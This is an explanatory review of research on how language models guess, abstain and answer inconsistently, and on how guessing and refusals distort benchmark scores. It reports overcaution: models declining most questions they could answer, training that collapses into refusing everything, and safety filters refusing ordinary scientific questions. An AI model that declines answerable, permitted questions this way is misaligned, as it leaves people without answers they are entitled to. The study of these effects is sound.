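Simply allowing models to decline can also sharply reduce how many questions they answer. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. Llama withheld nearly all its wrong answers, but also more than 99% of its right ones.

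Zong and colleagues' own method, I-CALM, has the model state its confidence, lists payoffs that include a reward for declining to answer, and adds principles such as always telling the truth. With it, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and gave 81% of its right ones. Without the request for confidence, its coverage (the share of questions it answered) fell from 56% to 25%, and it withheld many more right answers. Keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini at the same coverage, but worse for Gemini and Llama.

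### Where frontier models do respond

Some large models decline more questions as the threshold rises. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' Nature experiment did, but they still answered too often. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found the same with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 80B and Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option test and told the models to decline if their confidence was below a threshold that ranged from 0% to 100%. How often a model declined depended on both the threshold and the model's confidence, which they had measured beforehand.

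However, the models didn't switch between declining and answering at the stated threshold. With 80% confidence and a stated threshold of about 46%, GPT-4o should have answered every time, but it was equally likely to answer or decline. Moon points out that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered all of them, because even blind guesses would have been right more than 10% of the time.

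Too much caution reduces the number of right answers. In an earlier part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o decline to answer without giving it a threshold, and warned it that some questions might have no right option. Its wrong answers fell by 23 percentage points, from 36% of the questions to 13%, but its right answers fell by 34 points, from 64% to 30%.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of the difference from the penalty experiments. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold directly and presented declining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more useful than giving up. But with the same prompt, Gemma declined less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline most at a threshold of 100%.

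All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which had a much lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor. The newest models may therefore respond better to stated penalties.

### Training models to decline

If instructions don't work, developers can build the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each reply and becomes more likely to produce replies like those that earned higher rewards. The usual reward for questions with checkable answers works like accuracy scoring, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Mohamadi and colleagues instead gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each value of λ.

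On hard mathematics problems, the version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with λ = 0 got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. The version trained with λ = 10 got only 2.75% wrong, but it declined 34% of the problems and got about 63% right. A penalty of λ = 1 reduced wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered right answers by only one percentage point, to 87.6%. The next table shows each model's score out of 100 under different penalties, calculated from these results.

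| Penalty in the test | Trained with λ = 0 | Trained with λ = 1 | Trained with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 88 | 63 |
| 1 | 77 | 81 | 60 |
| 10 | −25 | 25 | 35 |

Each model does best under the penalty it trained with. The training seems to teach models some judgement about difficulty. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with penalties of 1 to 5 declined to answer 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

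The model could often solve the puzzles it declined. When Mohamadi and colleagues had the λ = 1 model retry each puzzle it had declined, for up to 64 attempts in all, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. An answer of "I don't know" therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability to solve a puzzle, since it can mean that one line of reasoning failed.

A large penalty can teach a model to decline every question, as happened on the logic puzzles at λ = 20. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) saw the same behavior in a small model when they varied the reward for declining four-option medical questions. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1. The test sets had only around 100 questions.

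| Reward for declining | Certainty needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Before training, and without the option to decline, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. At the highest reward, it gave about 22 fewer wrong answers and about 20 fewer right ones per 100 questions.

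*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically. If a model's answers lose points on average, declining earns more, so training makes declining more likely in general. Once the model declines every time, all its replies earn the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Developers usually add a term that penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but this may not prevent the collapse.

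The opposite problem is that a model that almost never declines before training may not learn to. On open-ended mathematics, Granite initially said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, so it almost never received the reward for declining. After reinforcement learning, it declined none. Jha and colleagues got it to decline 39% by first training it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, but its correct answers fell from 50% to 35%.

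### Training one model for every threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical if users want different levels of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on prompts that stated penalties from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points over that range, compared with 34 points across the separate models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on random thresholds did not respond to the threshold.

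Terven and colleagues identify one possible reason. At a threshold of 0.65, their scoring gives 0.35 for a right answer and −0.65 for a wrong one. At 0.85, it gives 0.15 and −0.85. The difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers is 1 in both cases. This type of training compares several replies to the same question and uses only the differences between their rewards. If none of the replies is "I don't know", the threshold cancels out and has no direct effect on training.

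In their own experiments with Qwen3-14B, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about 2 percentage points. Coverage fell by about the same amount in a comparison model trained with a reward that ignored the stated threshold. None of their changes to the training gave consistent gains across three runs.

Moon tried training on examples instead. OLMo 3 learned from prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, each paired with an answer or "I don't know" depending on the model's estimated chance of being right. It then answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered at least as many. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But it had learned to decline in response to a particular prompt, and asking it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered to 93%.

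*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents RLEC, a newer method that may work better. It trains a model to adapt its decisions to a confidence target in the prompt, without an outside program to apply the target.

### One level of knowledge, four scores

A score that penalises errors and allows abstention depends on what a model knows, how well it judges its own answers, and whether it follows the scoring rule. Model A from the first section knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses blindly on the other 40. With a penalty of 3 points, and so a threshold of 0.75, its expected score could be any of these:

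| What model A does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges its answers well and obeys the threshold | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Gives every answer a 70% chance of being right and obeys the threshold | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Declines 91 questions at random because the prompt mentions abstaining | 6.3 | 2.7 | 91 | −1.8 |
| Ignores the penalty and answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | −20 |

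Model A knows the same 60 answers in every row. Someone choosing a model to use under exactly these instructions may need only the final score, since all three abilities affect how useful the model is. But a researcher can't tell from that score how much the model knows.

Collecting a best guess after each refusal, as Zong and colleagues did, would show that model A can get about 70 answers right in every case, although that figure again includes lucky guesses. Running the same questions at several thresholds would show whether the model follows the rule. The second row would still be hard to interpret from the model's decisions at 0.75 alone, because a model that obeys the threshold but misjudges its answers would decline every question there, as would a model that always declines. At a threshold of 0.5, the model that obeys the threshold would answer all 100 questions.

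## What do repeated and reworded questions show?

A model that is only guessing should sometimes change its answer when a tester repeats the question. Models A, B and C from the first section each have an expected score of 70 out of 100, but they differ in how many questions they would get right both times. Model A knows 60 answers and has a 1/16 chance of guessing each of the other 40 right both times, so on average it gets 62.5 questions right twice. Model B knows 40 answers and has a 1/4 chance of guessing each of the other 60 right both times, so its average is 55. Model C has a 0.7 chance of getting any question right on each attempt, so its average is 49.

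The next table extends this to more tries, assuming that the models guess afresh each time.

| Tries | A, right every time | B, right every time | C, right every time | A, right at least once | B, right at least once | C, right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 55 | 49 | 77.5 | 85 | 91 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 41.9 | 16.8 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 2.8 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

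With more tries, the number of questions that each model, A or B, gets right every time approaches the number of answers it knows, while the number it gets right at least once approaches 100 regardless of how many it knows.

Two tries are enough for an estimate. Let a be the share of questions a model gets right on one try and b the share it gets right on both. If the model either knows an answer or guesses with a fixed success rate g, then

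g = (a − b)/(1 − a),

and the share of answers it knows is (a − g)/(1 − g). This gives a success rate of 0.25 and 60 known answers for model A, and 0.5 and 40 for model B. For model C it gives 0.7 and no known answers. Sood's package makes the same calculation when it compares answers before and after a course.

### When the second guess repeats the first

The estimate depends on the model making a new guess each time it is asked a question. Like Sood's method, it fails under greedy decoding, because the model repeats its lucky guesses. The error is smaller if the model repeats only some of its guesses. If model A repeated half of them, the formula would give about 66 known answers instead of 60.

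Random sampling doesn't guarantee fresh guesses either. Testers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a low temperature exaggerates small preferences. Suppose a model has no knowledge of the answer but is biased toward the letter A, giving it a probability of 0.4 and the other three letters 0.2 each. It picks A 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 77% of the time at 0.3.

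Testers can also change the prompt between tries. Each kind of change exposes some guesses and misses others.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Guesses it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The random draws | The whole prompt | Those that follow any strong preference |
| Shuffled options | The position of each option | All the wording | Those that follow hints in the options |
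| Paraphrases | The wording of the question | Usually the options and their order | Those that follow a favourite letter or hints in the options |
| Different context | The text around the question | The question and its options | Those that follow a favourite letter or hints in the options |

Shuffling the options works very well against a model's habit of favoring certain letters. If the right option appears once in each of four positions, a model that always answers A is right only once. But shuffling doesn't change the options' wording, and Ovcharov's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 showed that hints in the wording can lead a model to the right option in every order.

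These tests don't expose misconceptions, because someone who believes that heavier balls fall faster will say so whatever the question's order, wording or context. A changed answer doesn't prove guessing either, because a paraphrase can alter a question's meaning and an irrelevant sentence can distract a model that knows the answer.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat their answers by asking each question ten times at each of three temperatures. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU, and MedQA, a set of five-option medical exam questions. An answer counted as consistent if the model gave it at least nine times out of ten. A model choosing at random among four options would be consistent on about one question in 8,500, and a model choosing at random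 between two options would be consistent on about one in 47.

Small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) typically answered 50–80% of the questions consistently at the lowest temperature. The table shows results for three models on MMLU-Redux.

| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 58% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 43% | 7% |
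| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 48.5% | 41% | 33% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 46.5% | 24% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 80% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 78% | 16% |

Overall accuracy does not show this variation. Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to about a fifth of the questions varied across ten runs at a temperature of 0.3, but its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points.

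Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the same model's consistent wrong answers from 22% to 7%, so most of them were probably weak preferences rather than firm misconceptions. Its consistent right answers also fell by 15 points. If the answers that were consistent at 1.0 had also been consistent at 0.3, about half of the answers that became inconsistent had been right. Guesses between two options would be right about that often, and blind guesses only a quarter of the time, so the low temperature had made informed guesses look like settled answers.

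Llama 3.3 70B answered almost every question consistently at every temperature, so consistency did little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. At temperature 1.0, it still gave a consistent wrong answer to 16% of the questions, and 83% of its consistent answers were right, barely above its overall accuracy. Repetition alone can't show whether its consistent errors come from misconceptions, a preference for one answer letter or hints in the options. On MedQA, Mistral 7B Instruct answered 79% of the questions consistently at the lowest temperature, but only 29% of those answers were right.

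For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. They kept the options in their original order and took each model's most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. On average, the 34 models gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70–85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

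That average includes some models whose answers probably didn't depend on the questions. Six of the 34 had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%, as they would if each picked the same option number nearly every time. Answering this way would make a model consistent under rewording without requiring any knowledge.

This would also help explain an odd result. More consistent models were more accurate among those with over 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but less accurate among smaller ones (−0.51). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer because they have little understanding of the question, but say this doesn't explain why the most consistent of them are so often wrong. A model that always picks the same position would be consistent and wrong about three quarters of the time, which shuffling the options would have revealed.

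Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did, although the models' ranking hardly changed. Familiarity with the published wording could explain the drop, but so could faults in the paraphrases, which nobody had checked by hand. GPT-4o mini, which wrote them, was prompted to complete sentence fragments. That could have changed some HellaSwag questions, which require choosing how an unfinished passage continues.

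### Right once and right every time

Consistency measures of this kind count wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead counted how many questions a model gets right in at least one wording and how many in every wording. They treat the first figure as the upper limit of what the model knows and the second as what it knows reliably.

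The researchers tested 13 models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and two sets of mathematics problems, all with free-form answers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that were too similar to the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. They used deterministic decoding so that only the wording could change the answer. The table gives some of the results.

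| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7% | 63.0% | 16.9% |

About a third of GPT-4.1's right answers on SimpleQA therefore failed in at least one other wording. Its average accuracy over all the wordings was 37.4%, less than a percentage point below its original score, because gains on some questions nearly cancelled losses on others.

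Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on the original TruthfulQA questions, and also 16.9% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across the paraphrases of each question. The score didn't change because the model lost a third of its original right answers but gained the same number on other questions.

A model can miss the standard of being right every time for reasons other than guessing, such as declining to answer. A single "I don't know" disqualifies a question, and GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the original SimpleQA questions and 63.6% of the paraphrased ones.

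Faulty paraphrases are another reason. When people checked about 1,250 question pairs, they agreed with the automatic checks 97% of the time on SimpleQA and 92% on GSM8K, a mathematics set. If faults occur at random in 3% of paraphrases, about 22% of questions with eight paraphrases will have at least one faulty version. Some faults won't affect the answer, but adding wordings can lower the score and never raise it, whether the error comes from the model or the paraphrase.

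### Can one right answer be luck?

By contrast, the share of questions a model gets right at least once can only rise as wordings are added. On multiple-choice questions this soon makes the measure useless, as the table for models A, B and C shows. Faghih and colleagues reply that their questions have free-form answers. A model guessing the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from, so one right answer is strong evidence that a model has the information.

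The reply holds when the model has thousands of candidate answers, but partial knowledge can shorten the list. For example, a model may have learned roughly when a singer was active, leaving only ten plausible years for an album's release. If it picks one at random for each of ten wordings, it has a 65% chance of being right at least once. That chance falls to about 10% with 100 plausible answers and about 1% with 1,000. Some TruthfulQA questions effectively have only two answers, because the model either repeats a popular belief or contradicts it.

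Kim and colleagues studied how many wordings a tester needs, taking one right answer under any equivalent wording as a sign that knowledge is accessible. They retried questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, using up to 30 paraphrases as well as different instructions and sampling settings. An error was labelled a semantic illusion if any attempt succeeded and a confabulation if every attempt produced a confident wrong answer.

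The labels settled at about ten paraphrases, where their agreement with the labels from all 30 was about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With more paraphrases, the share of errors that moved from confabulation to semantic illusion rose only from 18% to 24%.

This is some evidence against pure luck. If the models had been guessing anew each time among ten plausible answers, 65% of the errors would have had at least one right answer after ten tries and 96% after 30, so the labels would have kept changing. But a settled label can still be wrong, because a lucky answer to the third paraphrase, for example, stays in the count however many wrong answers follow it.

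The share of right answers among the 30 paraphrases is more informative. When at least one paraphrase corrected an error, Gemma typically answered only about five of the 30 correctly (17%), and Llama about four (13%). A model would get the same rates if it picked at random among six to eight plausible answers, or if it had stored the fact but seldom retrieved it.

The wrong answers could help separate these explanations. If a model names the right year five times and 25 other years once each, the right year stands out and the model probably has some memory of it. If it names six years five times each, including the right one, the right year doesn't stand out. Both cases count as knowledge if a question only has to be answered correctly once.

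Kim and colleagues also checked whether the paraphrases hinted at the right answers. On average, paraphrasing a question didn't make the right answer more probable, and this held equally for errors that at least one paraphrase corrected and errors that none corrected. Hints are therefore not the main reason some errors were corrected, but luck could be.

The result also depends on which attempts count. For 62% of the errors in this experiment, at least one of ten variants produced a right answer. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered at least one rewording correctly for only 20% of the SimpleQA questions it had first got wrong. GPT-4.1 is a stronger model, but its recovery rate was lower, probably because Kim and colleagues also varied the instructions and sampling, and included easier trivia questions.

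If one right answer shows that a model has hidden knowledge, helping the model use that knowledge should raise its score. Faghih and colleagues tried this by having models write paraphrases of SimpleQA questions before answering.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Declined, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
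| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Six of the seven models tested got more answers right, which the researchers take as a sign that the method recovers knowledge. That is plausible for GPT-4.1, since nearly all the change was in right answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 8B, however, had mostly switched from declining to answer to guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about nine wrong answers for each additional right one, and Qwen3 8B gained more than 20.

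### Comparing the meaning of answers

Testers can also use the spread of a model's answers as a measure of its uncertainty. With free answers they first have to group replies that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this and then calculates

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the replies, or of their probability, in each group. Suppose a model answers "NYC" four times, "New York City" four times and "Boston" twice. Treating all three as different gives an entropy of 1.05 (using natural logarithms), but grouping the two names for New York gives 0.50. The entropy is zero if all the replies agree, so a steady misconception looks as certain as knowledge.

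Confident errors that persist however a question is worded can be harder to detect. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that use a measure of uncertainty to find wrong answers, including several that compare repeated replies. When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", the methods missed 50% of the confident errors that no wording corrected, compared with 36% of those that some wording did. Otherwise, they missed about a third of each. Results varied widely between methods, and those that used the model's internal activity were best at finding the persistent errors.

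Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tried to shift such answers by putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they remarked that an artist might release an EP in any year. They collected 30 answers with added sentences and 30 without, then scored each question by how little the distribution of answers changed.

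The next table compares this score with simple agreement between repeated answers and between answers to paraphrases. Each figure is the chance, averaged over 16 models, that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the score separates right from wrong answers no better than chance.

| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Paraphrases | Irrelevant sentence |
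|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic, free answers) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SimpleQA (facts, free answers) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The irrelevant sentence worked best on all four. Its score was also much better calibrated on SimpleQA, where the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.17, compared with 0.39 for repeated sampling. Repeated sampling gave high scores to wrong answers that the models kept repeating.

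But all three methods were weak on multiple-choice questions, particularly those from MMLU's statistics section. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that the models consistently got wrong, and they suggest shared misconceptions as the cause. Unfounded answers are also more likely to agree when there are only four options.

The scoring method may also contribute, because it compares distributions of answers rather than individual answers. A model that guesses evenly among four options, with and without the extra sentence, has the same distribution both times, so in principle it gets a perfect consistency score. Repeated sampling would reveal the guessing, because two of the model's answers to the same question would agree only a quarter of the time.

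### Right answers inside a model that answers wrongly

All these tests rely on what a model writes. Researchers with access to a model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe in their study, which found cases where the right answer ranked above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model that fails every repetition may therefore still know the answer.

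In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to pick the right option, then tested them on new questions from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Probe on Llama | Qwen2.5 7B's answers | Probe on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age (bias about age) | 59.9% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
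| GSM8K, with four options | 32.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 50.3% |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 54.7% | 54.9% | 65.2% | 65.4% |

On TruthfulQA, the probes answered correctly about 20 percentage points more often than the models did. Park and colleagues conclude that models often encode the right answer but fail to use it. The probes were linear: each one only computes a weighted sum of the activations for each option. A classifier this simple can't store the answers to questions it has never seen, so the information it uses must come from the model.

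That information may not be knowledge of the answer. The researchers trained the probes on right answers, so the probes could also learn what right answers in a particular benchmark have in common. TruthfulQA's distractors are often popular myths, and a model can represent an option as a familiar saying without representing it as false. After all, the small model trained in *Answer Matching* did well on TruthfulQA without seeing the questions.

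BBQ has a similar regularity, since the right answer to about half of its questions is that the text doesn't settle the matter. Llama chose that option for only 13–27% of the questions in the two BBQ sets tested, while the probes chose it for 38–51%. Part of the probes' advantage could come from learning to choose it more often.

The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation. The probes gained most where right answers share obvious features, and almost nothing on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, where a model mostly needs to know the subject. Probes trained on one benchmark also tended to work poorly on others. Park and colleagues interpret this as different tasks using different parts of the model's internal space, but probes that had learned patterns specific to one benchmark would fail in the same way. Some probes transferred successfully, mainly between benchmarks that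 need similar skills.

The researchers also altered activations so that the models' answers followed the probe. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. The gain shows that the information can influence the answer, but the alteration also adds what the probe learned from its training answers.

A test with free answers gives better evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use. A milder version of the alteration raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA questions without options from 41.7% to 44.2%, a slightly larger gain than with options (58.8% to 60.6%). Hints in the options can't explain the gain on questions without them, although a general push away from popular myths could. Training the same probe with the questions hidden would be a useful check. If it did almost as well, most of its advantage would come from the options.

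Researchers can avoid the problem of training on right answers by using the model's own output probabilities. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly ten models favoured starting a reply with an answer over a phrase such as "I don't know". On average, this preference was stronger for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one 81% of the time, yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The signal is clearly the model's own because the measure needs no probe, but it doesn't indicate which answer is right.

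## Which claims about capability depend on guessing?

People use benchmark scores to support three kinds of claim: that one model is better than another, that models are improving at a certain rate, and that a model has reached a certain level, such as an expert's. Guessing affects each kind differently.

The standard correction for guessing doesn't change how models rank on an ordinary multiple-choice test, but error penalties, other scoring schemes, item response theory and removing the answer options can. The standard correction has more effect on score levels and rates of improvement, because it lowers weak scores much more than strong ones. On a four-option test, it turns 30% into 6.7% but 94% into 92%.

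### Small gains near the floor

A blind guesser averages 25% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The standard error of a single run is √(0.25 × 0.75/198), or 3.1 percentage points, so about 95% of runs would score between 19% and 31%.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, lists Laguna M.1 at 27.0% and GPT-3.5 at 30.6%. A single run of blind guessing could produce either score. Vals AI tests models both with and without worked examples. If its figures average the two runs, blind guessing would plausibly score only 21–29%, so GPT-3.5 probably had some knowledge. Even then, two blind guessers would differ by as much as these two models about a quarter of the time.

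Repeating the test reduces this error. The research organisation Epoch AI ran most models 16 times, which lowers a blind guesser's standard error to 0.8 points. But Yi-34B-Chat still averaged 15%, far below the 25% expected by chance, because it got no credit when its replies didn't follow the required format. A model that guesses blindly and formats 60% of its answers properly would score 15%. A successor that also guesses blindly but formats every answer properly would score 25% without any gain in knowledge.

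More runs don't remove differences between testers' methods. Anthropic announced 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points.

### Guesses near the ceiling

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives Mythos 5 a score of 94.1% on GPQA-Diamond, averaged over five runs. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. If the models either know an answer or guess blindly, lucky guesses contributed about 2.0 points to Mythos 5's score and 1.2 points to Astra's.

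Informed guesses can contribute far more. If a model's guesses succeed at a rate g, it makes an average of g/(1 − g) right guesses for each wrong answer. The table applies this to Mythos 5, which got 5.9% of the questions wrong.

| Success rate of guesses | Right answers that were guesses | Known answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind) | 2.0% | 92.1% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 88.2% |
| 75% | 17.7% | 76.4% |
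| 90% | 53.1% | 41.0% |

The last row counts as guessing only under a strict definition of knowledge, but the score alone can't rule out any of these rows.

The two-point estimate for blind guesses could also be too high, because some errors near the ceiling, each worth half a point, are not failed guesses. Land and Bikel analysed 165 GPQA-Diamond questions and found six that weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to agree on a plausible wrong option. The questions and answer key may also contain mistakes. Of three questions checked by hand for *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), one probably had the wrong answer marked as right, one was ambiguous and one listed the same distractor twice.

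The top nine models on Vals AI's leaderboard scored between 93.4% and 95.5%, a difference of four questions. Rankings within this range mean little, because if two equally good models each guess blindly on 16 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.4 questions.

How refusals are scored can affect a benchmark result much more than luck does. Claude Fable 5's safety filters block some scientific questions, and Vals AI normally passed these to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting the refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA-Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%.

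The claim that models now beat experts on these questions depends little on guessing. Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Correcting for blind guesses lowers the experts' score to 53% and Mythos 5's to 92%, which widens the gap between them from 29 points to 39.

The human baselines usually cited for GPQA-Diamond, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, are a bigger problem because they must describe other questions or other people. Vals AI explains that the benchmark contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. On those questions, the validators would score 100% and the non-experts at most 33%.

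### How a chance floor distorts trends

The next table shows three of Vals AI's results before and after correction.

| Model | Accuracy | Corrected for blind guesses | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.3% | 33.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 93.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-4o's accuracy is 1.6 times GPT-3.5's, but its corrected score is 4.5 times as high. The second ratio is very unstable. It would be about 10 if GPT-3.5 had scored three points lower, and about 3 if GPT-3.5 had scored three points higher.

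Error rates are a better basis for a trend because the correction for guessing multiplies every model's error rate by the same number. The error rate fell by a factor of 11 between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with or without the correction.

The number of options also affects how fast progress looks. Suppose a model goes from knowing 20% of the answers to knowing 40%, and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score rises by 15 points on the four-option MMLU (from 40% to 55%) but by 18 points on the ten-option MMLU-Pro (from 28% to 46%). Under the same assumption, a score of 50% means the model knows a third of the answers on MMLU but 44% on MMLU-Pro.

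When a model scores lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, the lower guessing floor explains only part of the drop. If a model knows 60% of the answers on both and guesses the rest, the floor accounts for 6 points (70% against 64%), and it can never account for more than 15. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) notes that MMLU-Pro also added questions that need more reasoning. The same paper describes another way to lower the floor, CircularEval, which gives credit only if a model answers correctly under every rotation of the options. A model that guesses at random on each rotation of a four-option question has a 1 in 256 chance of getting credit.

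These calculations treat MMLU-Pro's floor as 10%, although a small model trained to answer from the options alone reached 41%. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 90.1% by the time Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its index. That score corresponds to knowing 89% of the answers if the floor is 10%, and 83% if it is 41%.

A benchmark shows little further progress once scores are near its maximum. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 86% to 93%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, accuracy rose from below 10% to 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Anthropic plans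 to stop reporting it.

### From a score to a capability

Even a corrected score measures performance on only one test, while claims about capability are usually broader. In psychology, construct validity is how well a measurement reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not whether it does well on a particular mathematics benchmark.

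Kearns estimates capabilities from many benchmarks together. Existing methods from social science ignore the size of the language models, so the capabilities they find often just track size. Methods from computer science ignore measurement error. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, and the scores also include measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the computer science methods did.

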